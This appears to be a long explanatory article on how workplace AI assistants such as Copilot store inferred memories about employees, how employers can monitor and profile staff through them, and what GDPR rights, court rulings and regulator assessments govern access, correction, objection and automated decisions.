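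Anthropic's limits do much more to keep individuals from being identified than to prevent permanent monitoring. An employer may learn that a team uses Claude for private matters but, if the filter works, not whose matters they are. But two reports a month would be enough to cover the whole year, even though each uses only a sample of the transcripts. ÖGB and Anthropic mostly agree about how far the product can identify individuals, but disagree about whether a warning is a sufficient safeguard. ÖGB names no employer that has misused a report, though the product had launched only nine days earlier. It also notes that in Austrian workplaces with a works council, monitoring that affects human dignity requires a works agreement, so an employer there could not rely on Anthropic's warning alone.

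Some press coverage overstated what managers see. *Les nouveaux rapports intelligents de Claude d'Anthropic* (2026) says managers can read employees' work conversations and flag those they consider off topic, whereas Anthropic's guide describes summaries of sessions. A summary could be worse for Anna than the transcript, which would at least show that she found two of the errors herself. She cannot run the report to check how Claude described her unless she has one of the authorised roles.

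Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, doubts that users will stay anonymous, because outsiders have already used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of Anthropic's anonymised data. A manager would find this easier, since he already knows who is working on what.

### When the worker leaves

If Anna resigns, she loses the assistant and everything it remembers for her, but her employer can keep that material. When a company deletes a departed employee's Microsoft account, any Copilot messages under a retention policy move to an "inactive mailbox", where the policy still applies and administrators can search the contents. Microsoft describes this process for prompts and responses. It probably applies to preserved memories too, since memories are stored in the same mailbox and now have their own policies. In Claude's company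 plans, the Primary Owner can remove her access while the organisation continues to manage the data in her account.

Anna wants the wrong note about her numeracy deleted. She may also want to take with her the instructions, examples and corrections she used to teach the assistant to work as she does. *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, by Andreas Ekelhart of the University of Vienna and three colleagues at Edith Cowan University in Australia, is mainly about this second kind of material. It defines expertise capture as the absorption of workers' applied knowledge and judgment into AI resources that an organisation controls. Capture occurs when a worker contributes judgment, a system stores it in a form it can keep using, and the organisation still holds the result after the worker has stopped contributing.

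The paper starts from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man called Otto relies on a notebook as part of his memory. Otto owns his notebook, but an employee's assistant usually runs in the employer's tenant, under access and retention rules that she may have no power to set. The employer also has a claim, because it pays for the work and the infrastructure and has to protect its clients' secrets. The paper therefore rejects simple individual ownership and examines what people can still find, separate and remove once the parties have agreed who should get what.

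Its main example begins with a customer-support worker who rejects an assistant's unsuitable reply and writes an approved hardship exception instead. The system logs both replies and who made the correction. A quality team reviews the log and turns the better reply into a model example. Software converts the example into an embedding, a list of numbers that helps the assistant find it when a similar case comes up. The company also uses pairs of rejected and corrected replies to tune an adapter, a small add-on to the language model, and then builds the adapter into the next version of the assistant.

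The worker's contribution becomes harder to trace at each stage, and the paper groups the stages into four families of transformation. Storing the replies in the log is replicative because it keeps a recognisable copy of the original. Anyone who wants to delete or export a reply has to find every copy, including those in indexes and caches. Turning the reply into an example and an embedding is derivative because the new items interpret or condense it. The company can still delete these items, but they may mix the worker's judgment with a client's circumstances and the firm's own procedures, in which case nobody can cleanly separate her share and hand it over.

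Tuning the adapter is parametric, so her correction survives only as tiny changes in the adapter's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, mixed with the effects of thousands of other corrections. The company can delete the whole adapter but cannot remove one person's contribution from it. Retraining without her data is expensive and requires a clean copy of everyone else's data. Approximate "unlearning" methods can damage the model's other abilities, and checking that they worked is hard. Building the adapter into a new assistant is propagative. The new system may reproduce what she taught the old one without containing any of her text, and deleting the source may have no effect on it.

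Retention rules for the original data do not automatically apply to a model tuned on that data. If a company tunes a model on its logs in the second week and deletes the logs after ninety days, the model stays the same. Companies have a commercial reason to tune models this way. In a study the paper cites, more than 5,000 staff received an assistant trained on successful support workers' conversations, which made the best workers' habits available to the others. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and lower-skilled workers gained most.

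Copilot's memory belongs to the first two families. The emails and chats are copies, and the note about Anna is a derivative, which the paper calls profile inference. Using the note does not alter the model, so the employer can still delete the note as a single item. The later stages become relevant if the employer also trains a model on her chats and corrections. Anna could not find out from her memory settings whether it does.

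### Would provenance, extraction and exit help?

The paper proposes three measures that employers and vendors would have to build in before a dispute arises. The first is to record the provenance of each contribution whenever a system stores or transforms it, including who supplied it, where it came from, its purpose, how confidential it is and what the company later made from it. Current products do part of this. Copilot's communication memory links each summary to its source, but a saved memory can remain after the chat that produced it is gone, and the audit log doesn't record changes to memory. An administrator could list most of the entries in Anna's mailbox on her last day, but couldn't reconstruct how each one was created or where the company has reused it.

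Provenance records would also show Anna the requests behind her wrong entry, though not whether the inference was correct. But they would link each correction and example to a named employee, so a manager could use them to count who contributes most. The company would need to restrict access to these records at least as strictly as to the memories.

The second measure is extraction. Before a worker leaves, the system would separate what she may take from what must stay. The paper suggests that the system write each memory in two parts, the general lesson and the case behind it. Anna could then take her rule of comparing totals with the bank statement before sending a report, but not the name of the client whose figures never matched.

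Many entries won't divide so neatly. In the support example, the judgment that a customer deserves an exception may be the worker's skill, but the conditions for granting one are probably company policy, and a single sentence can contain both. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows whether software can separate them reliably, and recommends that people review the results. That review takes time, and the reviewer would normally work for the employer, which has reason to label doubtful items as confidential. "Needs help with quantitative work" is neither a lesson Anna wants to keep nor a secret the company needs to protect, so a procedure that only sorted material into these two groups would have no rule for deleting it.

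A related design would avoid some of the sorting by keeping prompts, preferences and general lessons in a store that belongs to the worker, or that she and her employer govern together. Project facts would remain in the company's systems. The design is based on the personal data store, which lets consumers hold their own data and decide which services may use it. The paper notes that the employer's greater power limits how freely anyone can make such decisions at work. Still, Anna could read a joint store, unlike a hidden mailbox folder.

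The third measure is an exit procedure that both sides can carry out and check. The system would use the provenance records to list everything connected with the departing worker. The employer would then remove, export or redact each item, or record that it cannot be removed because it has been absorbed into a model's weights. A final check would compare the exported material with the list and scan it for confidential details. No current platform offers the whole sequence, and according to the paper, parts of it will probably depend on vendors, because memory formats and logs are internal to their products. Employers would need the same access when they change vendors, so they have their own reason to demand it when they buy a system.

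An exit procedure must also allow for tax, audit and employment rules, or a pending lawsuit, that may require the company to keep material Anna wants deleted. The procedure could still take the note out of active use and limit who can open the preserved copy, which matters more to her than whether a copy exists. She would need to start before her last day, while she can still log in, read her entries and object to them.

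Workers may respond by contributing less. The paper cites research showing that people withhold knowledge when they expect employers to use it against them. An employee can withhold knowledge from a colleague by keeping quiet, but withholding it from an assistant may mean giving up the tool her team now works through. She might instead switch to a private assistant, which the company's access and retention rules don't cover.

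The value of these measures depends heavily on timing. An employer that records provenance from the start can remove a worker's corrections before it tunes a model on them. If it waits until the worker resigns to ask what belonged to whom, the corrections may already be in the model's weights, and during the exit procedure it can only record that they are there.

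## When may an employer let an assistant profile its staff?

Anna's employer may keep the entry "needs help with quantitative work" only if it has a lawful reason to hold it. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data. A private employer that provides an assistant will usually look to the employee's consent, the employment contract or its own legitimate interests. It must also follow the principles in Article 5, which require a defined purpose, accurate data and no more data than necessary for that purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads a recent ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as confirming that these principles are binding and not just aids to interpretation.

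### Who is responsible for the memory

The employer is the controller for memory in its tenant. A vendor also becomes a controller if it starts deciding why and how to use the data (Article 28(10)). Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators agree common positions, a processor may choose technical details such as the software, but the controller has to decide which data to process, for how long and who gets access.

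Copilot's memory fits this division badly. Microsoft's software selects what to store about Anna and rewords and discards entries, while the employer can only switch personalisation on or off. Microsoft is therefore arguably deciding matters reserved for the controller. The guidelines let a processor offer a standard service, as long as the customer receives a proper description and makes the final decision to use it. Microsoft can say that employers make this decision when they leave memory on. But memory is on by default, so an employer may have made the decision without noticing. Microsoft probably remains a processor while it uses the entries only to serve that customer, and would become a controller if it used them for its own purposes.

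Microsoft is already the controller for Copilot's Bing searches, as two Danish government agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, explain in their assessment of Copilot for public authorities, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). When Copilot searches the web, it turns the user's request into a short query, removes identifying details and sends the query to Bing with technical data about the device. Under its terms, Microsoft may not train generative models on these queries or share them with advertisers. But it still decides what happens to the queries, and the agencies cannot rule out that it could link the technical data to a person through its licence records. Microsoft also anonymises system logs for its own business use, and the agencies consider it the controller of the logs only for that step.

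The data controller and the people who run the tenant may belong to different organisations. Statens It, the Danish state's IT agency, manages one shared tenant for the authorities it serves. Each authority is the controller for its own staff, but Statens It administers the system that stores the assistant's memory of them.

### Consent, contract and legitimate interest

Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board considers this unlikely at work, because employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It allows exceptions where refusing does the employee no harm. It gives the example of a film crew that wants to record part of an office, where employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

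An assistant's memory could come close to this if Anna had to switch it on and could do her job just as well without it. Copilot's memory is on by default, which has the same defect as a box ticked in advance. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about website cookies, that such a box is not consent. German law accepts consent at work more readily where the employee gains an advantage or shares the employer's interest. Anna benefits from not having to explain her projects every morning, but she hardly benefits from a note that she is weak with numbers. Her consent would also not cover the colleagues and customers whose emails Copilot summarises.

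The employment contract provides little more justification. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Meta could provide a social network without personalised content, even if Facebook's users might find it useful. Anna's employer can likewise employ her as an analyst without an assistant that remembers her habits.

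That leaves legitimate interests. The employer must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the employee's own interests must not outweigh it. The first condition is easy to meet, since the court accepted in 2024 that even a purely commercial interest can qualify. That case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' data to sponsors for payment.

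Necessity is harder to show, because the employer must have no less intrusive way to get much the same result. Custom instructions and saved memories would give staff many of the benefits without drawing inferences from their private messages. Copilot's all-or-nothing switch is a poor defence, because a missing setting in a product the employer chose doesn't make the extra processing necessary.

The balance of interests depends partly on what Anna can reasonably expect. She would expect an assistant with a memory to store her current projects and preferred date format, but not to turn her requests for a second check into a judgment of her ability. An employer therefore has a good case for keeping the first kind of entry and a weak one for keeping the second, but Copilot does not let it allow one and block the other. If the employer relies on legitimate interests, Anna also has a right to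 object, which the next section covers. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks and normally need a task laid down in law.

### Helping Anna and assessing her

Suppose the employer has a valid basis for letting the assistant remember how Anna works, and her manager then reads the entry while choosing staff for a forecasting project. Anna's main protection is Article 5, which forbids reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which the employer collected them.

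Article 6(4) lists what the employer must weigh: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context and the relationship between the parties, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. In Anna's case, nearly all of these factors count against the manager. Writing help has little to do with staff selection, she depends on the employer for her living, and she could lose the project. The data are not legally sensitive, but they are an unchecked guess. Her manager would need a separate justification for using them, such as a specific law or her free consent.

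An employer might try to avoid the problem by announcing at the start that the assistant will both help staff and assess them. The GDPR requires the purpose to be specific, so a vague phrase such as "personnel purposes" would not be enough. The employer would also need a legal basis for the assessment, and would have to show that it needs the assistant's guesses about Anna when it could look at her forecasts. The announcement would probably discourage staff from asking the assistant for help.

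Regulators have made a different argument that helps employers. Norway's data protection authority wrote in 2024 that Copilot is a means to a purpose, not a purpose in itself. The Danish authority took the same approach in June 2024 to an insurer that recorded customer calls for quality control and had software analyse them. It held that the analysis had no separate purpose, so the insurer could rely on the legal basis it already had for recording. This reasoning is sensible for drafting letters but awkward for staff assessment. Most companies already appraise staff, so an employer could call the assistant merely a new means of doing so. The answer has to depend on the purpose for which the employer collected the chats, and Anna wrote hers to get a spreadsheet checked.

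Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It applied the regulators' reasoning to grounding, the step in which Copilot searches a user's files and emails for material relevant to her request. They compare it to a caseworker looking up earlier decisions before drafting a new one, and conclude that it has no separate purpose. But they call this conclusion "ikke utvivlsom", not beyond doubt, because neither courts nor regulators have settled the point. They also say that Copilot does not retain the material after it answers. Their argument is much weaker for Copilot's memory, which stores notes about each user in that user's mailbox for later sessions.

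### Conclusions about health and other sensitive matters

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain kinds of data, including data on health, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and duties under employment law, but not an employer's legitimate interests.

The prohibition also covers conclusions that someone could draw from ordinary data. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish declarations of their interests online. It held that Article 9 protected a partner's name because the name could reveal sexual orientation. In the Meta case it added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it.

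An entry that Anna may have dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, would be health data even if she doesn't have it, whereas an entry that she needs help with quantitative work is not. Copilot could infer dyscalculia from her requests, or record a real illness from an email in which she explains an absence. The employer cannot filter such entries out, but it can at least switch personalisation off for groups whose messages contain a lot of sensitive information, such as the works council and the company doctor.

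### The duty to assess the impact

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. In the DPIA, the employer describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority. EU regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs, any two of which are usually enough to require a DPIA. Inferred memory has at least three, since it evaluates people, uses new technology and concerns employees, whom the guidelines count as vulnerable because they depend on their employer.

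Vendors help customers document a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but leave the assessment itself to them. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template that describes the product, and each customer has to add its own settings, uses and risks.

The Danish assessment is a detailed example of such a document. The agencies assessed three uses of Copilot, none of which includes profiling, and concluded that authorities could lawfully use it for them. They accepted that users might profile themselves or others anyway, and rated this risk high for an internal support chat and for casework on citizens. They lowered the ratings to low and medium after counting the measures they had planned against misuse in general. They expected mild consequences in the support chat partly because a user would recognise a wrong prediction about herself, but she can do that only if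 she sees the prediction. The finance agency's data protection officer lists the dependence on organisational measures among the central risks. An authority that leaves memory on would have to extend the assessment, because the software itself would then profile users, which the three approved uses exclude.

### The Dutch assessment of Copilot

The best-known independent assessment comes from SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, which had the consultancy Privacy Company examine the paid education version of Copilot. The first assessment, in December 2024, found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, and SURF advised its members against using the product.

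Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) gives SURF's reasons for concluding that organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. SURF could not establish what personal data Microsoft collected about people's use of Copilot, and called the company's information "incomplete and incomprehensible". It also worried that users would trust false statements Copilot made about people, such as a professor or politician. The Dutch government's purchasing office for large software vendors, SLM, reached the same conclusion in a memo reproduced in Gemeente.nu's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025). SLM had also begun a wider assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but suspended it because it lacked methods suited to this kind of AI.

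Microsoft then made changes, and SURF had the assessment redone. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (September 2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's keeping of pseudonymised usage data for 18 months. SURF now allowed limited use but urged restraint. Institutions had to write clear policies, block access to Bing, monitor the quality of the work and pass on complaints about wrong personal data. The low ratings held only for institutions that took these measures, and SURF warned that the medium risks could become high again.

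Kimmijser (2026) reported in May, in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, that after a further reassessment that year SURF and SLM had left their advice unchanged and the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser, who is Microsoft's public-sector lead in the Netherlands, describes the result more positively than Privacy Company did, stressing that responsible use "continues to be possible". On the accuracy risk, Kimmijser argues that Copilot supports users and doesn't take decisions, so people should review what it produces. That works for a draft letter, which somebody reads before sending it, but nobody reviews an inferred memory before Copilot starts using it.

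After talks with works councils, Microsoft introduced a "Workplace Harm" filter that is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace communications. If it works, a manager who asks Copilot how good Anna is with numbers should not get a judgement. Privacy Company criticised the lack of information about the filter, and institutions could not adjust it or switch it off. It is unclear whether the filter applies to what Copilot infers for its own memory. An employer should test whether the filter works and whether it covers those inferences before relying on it in its own assessment.

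### What national law and works agreements can change

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employees' data, by law or by collective agreement, including works agreements. These rules must contain suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly regarding transparency, transfers of data within a corporate group, and monitoring systems at work. The Court of Justice has read this condition strictly in two German cases.

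The first began with video lessons during the Covid-19 pandemic. The education ministry of the state of Hesse asked pupils or their parents for consent to livestreamed teaching but did not ask the teachers, relying on a state law that allowed data processing necessary for the employment relationship. The teachers' staff council sued. In March 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-34/21 that a national provision does not count as a more specific rule if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. Courts must disregard such a provision unless it meets the GDPR's separate requirements for a legal basis in national law.

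The ruling has consequences beyond Hesse because section 26(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act, the main German provision on employee data, has almost the same wording. Most German lawyers now assume that private employers can no longer rely on it and must use Article 6 directly. The employer still has to show that an assistant's memory of its staff is necessary.

In C-65/23, an employer had moved staff data into Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, for testing. According to the law firm Härting, the legal basis was a works agreement under section 26(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. One employee claimed compensation, and the Court of Justice had to decide whether an employer and works council may agree that processing is necessary when it would fail the GDPR's ordinary tests. German labour courts had largely allowed them some leeway, according to CMS's *European Court of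 Justice*, but the Court refused it in its December 2024 judgment. LexBlog reports that a works agreement must respect the GDPR's principles and its rules on legal bases and sensitive data, and that courts may review it in full.

The German Federal Labour Court applied the answer in May 2025. The employer had sent its parent company more data than the agreement allowed, including the employee's salary, private address and tax number. The employee had asked for €3,000 and received €200 for losing control of the data. He no longer disputed the transfers the agreement covered, so the court did not have to decide whether the agreement was valid.

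A works agreement can therefore tighten the rules on Anna's profile, for example by banning managers from reading it, but it cannot make an unnecessary profile lawful. This protects her against a works council that signs too readily. It also means employers can no longer treat the council's signature as proof that they comply with data protection law. Whether the council can block the assistant altogether is a separate question of co-determination.

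### How courts and regulators have dealt with monitoring

The leading human rights case concerned a Romanian sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had asked him to set up a messaging account for customers. In 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. He knew the company banned private use, but the Romanian courts had not checked whether it had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

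The court's criteria apply well to an assistant. They include whether the employer gave advance notice of the nature and extent of the monitoring, whether it had a legitimate reason, whether milder means were available, and what it does with the results. A general notice that the company "may monitor IT systems" would probably not lead Anna to expect an administrator to search what Copilot has concluded about her.

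Italy goes further in Article 4 of its Workers' Statute of 1970. An employer needs an agreement with union representatives or a permit from the labour inspectorate to install equipment that can monitor staff remotely, and may install it only for organisational needs, safety or the protection of company property. A 2015 reform exempted tools that employees use to do their work. An assistant looks like such a tool, but the exemption may not cover its memory. Italy's data protection authority took a similar view of email in 2024. It treated records of who wrote to whom, and when, as part of the tool if the employer kept them for generally no more than 21 days, and required an agreement or permit for longer storage. In 2025 it fined the region of Lombardy €50,000, partly for keeping such records for 90 days without an agreement.

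The French regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 for excessive monitoring. The company filmed staff continuously with sound and had carried out no impact assessment. Its software took regular screenshots and counted employees as inactive after three to fifteen minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, and the company could deduct that time from their pay. The CNIL objected that people also work in meetings and on the phone. Anna's employer would make the same kind of mistake if it read her requests for checks as incompetence, since both digital traces have several possible explanations. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 over cameras hidden in fake smoke detectors in its stockrooms.

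The German case closest to an assistant's memory involved no AI. Managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg for years kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, some of which they learned about in friendly conversations after a holiday or sick leave. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them in decisions about staff. The practice came to light in 2019, when a configuration error made the files visible across the company for a few hours. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020. The notes broke the law, and an employer that let software write similar notes and used them in the same way would have no better defence.

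### Germany's unfinished employee data law

German governments have promised a separate law on employee data for many years. The most recent draft dates from October 2024, a few weeks before the governing coalition collapsed. According to the insurer Allianz's entry in the parliamentary lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Reform des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes*, 2026), the draft contained detailed rules on processing, consent and employees' rights, and went far beyond section 26. Bitkom (2025), the digital industry's association, called it too strict and bureaucratic, and objected especially to its rules on necessity, purpose limitation, monitoring and AI. Purpose limitation would have mattered most to Anna, because it keeps her assistant separate from her appraisal.

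Employers are still lobbying against a revival of plans for a standalone employee data protection act. In its lobby register entry of May 2026, the Bavarian business association argues that the GDPR and the existing federal act protect staff sufficiently (Lobbyregister, *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes*, 2026). The labour ministry (BMAS) has listed employee data among its topics, separately from its achievements, and aims both to use the opportunities of the data economy and to protect employees' personality rights.

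The governing coalition's plans of July 2026 mainly call for fewer rules. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026) promises simpler national data protection, a single code for data law and fewer company data protection officers in small and medium-sized firms. Its section on data protection does not mention a law on employee data. The programme also commits Germany to seeking an EU-level exemption from the GDPR for these firms. If the EU agreed, their employees could lose most of the protections described here.

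Supervision may change sooner. Each of the 16 federal states has its own authority for private companies, and these authorities sometimes interpret the GDPR differently. *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the cabinet agreed on 2 December 2026 to move supervision of private companies almost entirely to the federal data protection commissioner. The two-page plan is not yet a bill. *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026) criticises the government's apparent intention to bypass the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The Bundesrat's own bill would keep supervision with the states and make them cooperate more closely (Bundestag, *Bundesrat will Bundesdatenschutzgesetz ändern*, 2026). For now, Anna would still take a complaint about her employer to a state authority.

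## What can a worker demand to see, correct or stop?

Anna's employer, as controller, has to answer any demand she makes about the entry "needs help with quantitative work", normally within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. She can dispute the entry without showing it to her manager by writing to the company's data protection officer, whom German law requires to keep her identity secret unless she agrees otherwise. Someone in IT will probably still have to search her mailbox.

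### Seeing the entry

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Anna to a copy of her personal data. An employer might reply that this covers only the chats she wrote, not the software's conclusions about her. The Court of Justice has ruled on two similar disputes, with different results.

In *YS* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about them in the memos, such as names and dates of birth, were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. It treated the analysis as information about how the authority had applied the law, which applicants could not check and correct as they could a date of birth.

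In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, as long as they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

Anna's entry is much closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal memo. It judges her ability, its purpose is to change how the assistant treats her, and it could affect her career. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access, controllers must also hand over inferred data, including the results of personalisation. But the court never overruled *YS*, so an employer could still argue that the reasoning a model writes out before it stores a note is "analysis". That argument is weak because the reasoning would be about Anna's behaviour, whereas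 the Dutch memo was about the law.

Her request therefore covers the entry, any earlier versions that a retention policy has preserved, and any copy in an export or appraisal. It also covers what Copilot has stored about her in her manager's mailbox, such as summaries of emails that mention her, though the employer may have to black out details about other people. She should name these places in her request, because in 2021 Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a former employee's claim for copies of his emails on the ground that he had not described them precisely enough for a court to enforce an order.

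She can also ask who has looked at the entry. In a 2023 case, an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer wanted to know which colleagues had opened his customer file. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and his colleagues' interests had to be weighed first. If the company keeps a record of searches, Anna might learn that someone searched her memories in May to prepare an appraisal.

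The right covers only data that the employer is already processing, so it probably doesn't extend to an opinion of Anna that Copilot could generate on request but hasn't yet.

### When is an opinion inaccurate?

Article 16 lets Anna have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. It doesn't define accuracy. This rarely causes trouble with a date of birth, but "needs help with quantitative work" is ambiguous. It could be a record that she has asked for help, which the chat log would confirm. It could be a prediction that she will want help again, which only her later behaviour can test. Or it could be a judgement that she cannot do such work alone, and two competent colleagues might disagree about that.

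In their guidelines on profiling, EU regulators discuss a prediction of this kind, in which a surgery's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. Even if he never falls ill, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it only stated a probability. According to the guidelines, he can still add a statement to it. An employer could likewise tell Anna that people who ask for many checks are more likely to need help, but it would then have to show that this is true. The surgery could cite medical statistics, whereas Microsoft publishes no error rates for Copilot's inferences.

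The employer has another defence in *Nowak*, where the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. Nowak could not correct his wrong answers, because the script was supposed to show what he knew on the day of the exam. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, they did not record what the examiner had thought of his answers. If a court applied this mechanically to Anna's case, the note would always be accurate, because it records what the software concluded.

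That would make the right worthless for inferred memories. The comparison with an exam also fails, because an examiner applies a marking standard to answers written for assessment, whereas Anna wrote her requests to get spreadsheets checked and no qualified person assessed her. Legal scholars Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions, both under current law and as good policy. Their view seems the better one, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided a case about a software-generated opinion of someone's abilities.

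Anna's best approach is to challenge the basis for the opinion. If the assistant mistook a joke in her boss's leaving speech for her own words, the factual basis is wrong. If she has since mastered pivot tables, the note is out of date, and Article 5 requires the employer to keep data up to date where necessary. She might also argue that the entry is incomplete because it omits the forecasts she built without help. Her case is hardest if every request is genuine and recent but the assistant inferred too much from them. She then has to argue about purpose. A dozen requests for checks may be enough to decide how long an explanation should be, but they are a poor basis for a statement about her competence.

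Anna may have to provide evidence that the entry is wrong. In a 2025 case about a Hungarian register that had recorded a refugee's gender wrongly, the Court of Justice accepted that an authority may ask for evidence that is relevant and reasonably sufficient. For Anna, this could be a few of her own models or a colleague's confirmation. While the employer checks, she can demand under Article 18 that it stop using the entry.

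The employer will usually find it easier to delete a single note than to argue about it. Anna then gets a quick result but no finding that the note was wrong, which she would want if a manager had already read it. Her appraisal is also the employer's record, so she can ask for a correction there too. Article 16 does not cover what a manager remembers but has not recorded.

### Objecting and deleting

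If the employer relies on legitimate interests, Anna can object to the profiling under Article 21 for reasons specific to her situation. She doesn't have to show that the entry is inaccurate. The employer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

The employer would struggle to find compelling grounds for a note that exists mainly to give the worker better answers, since she doesn't want them. It has a stronger case for chat logs kept for security investigations or a lawsuit. She also has the right to object where a public authority relies on its official tasks, but not where the employer relies on a contract or a legal duty. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw her consent instead. An employer that claims the contract as its basis would therefore also take away her right to object, which is one more reason to examine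 that claim closely.

A successful objection leads to erasure under Article 17. Anna can also demand erasure if the employer no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for them. The employer can refuse to the extent that it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs them for legal claims. If it needs emails about a disputed contract for a legal claim, it can't keep everything else in the mailbox on that ground. The ban on incompatible reuse still applies to whatever it keeps.

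The assistant could recreate a deleted entry, so Anna should object to the inference as well as the entry. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, which gives her a reasonable argument that her employer should offer something better than Copilot's all-or-nothing switch. The employer would have to get that from Microsoft.

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, helps a worker least. It covers data she has provided, which regulators interpret as including records of her activity but not conclusions a company draws from them. It also applies only to processing based on consent or a contract.

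### Is an appraisal based on a summary an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person state her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

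For years companies could avoid Article 22 by saying that a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates a score for how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

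Suppose Anna's manager asks an assistant to summarise her year before her appraisal, and the summary says she struggles with numbers. He has worked with her for three years, discusses the point with her and gives her a good rating anyway. Article 22 doesn't apply, because he used the summary as one source among several and departed from it. Now suppose he has 60 people to appraise in a week and pastes the summaries into the forms. Regulators' guidelines require more than token human involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who never disagrees with the software would fail that test, and after *SCHUFA* the summary itself could count as the decision.

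Most appraisals will fall between these two, and an employer has some good arguments that *SCHUFA* doesn't extend to them. The court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to do so. Anna's employer, by contrast, is a single controller that both makes the appraisal and runs the assistant. A score also produces a predictable result at a threshold, while a paragraph of text can lead one manager to offer training and another to withhold a bonus. Finally, losing a place on a forecasting project may not be significant enough, though losing a promotion or a job would be.

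Anna would have to show how strongly her manager relied on the summary, which is difficult because he is the one who knows. It would be good evidence if several managers had followed the assistant's wording almost without exception. Anna cannot see her colleagues' appraisals to check this, but a works council might be able to.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 15 also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, *SCHUFA* left open how much this covers. The Court of Justice of the EU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

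A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her showed very good credit. The Vienna court's expert thought CK should receive the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

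The Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. However complex the system, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be sufficient, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

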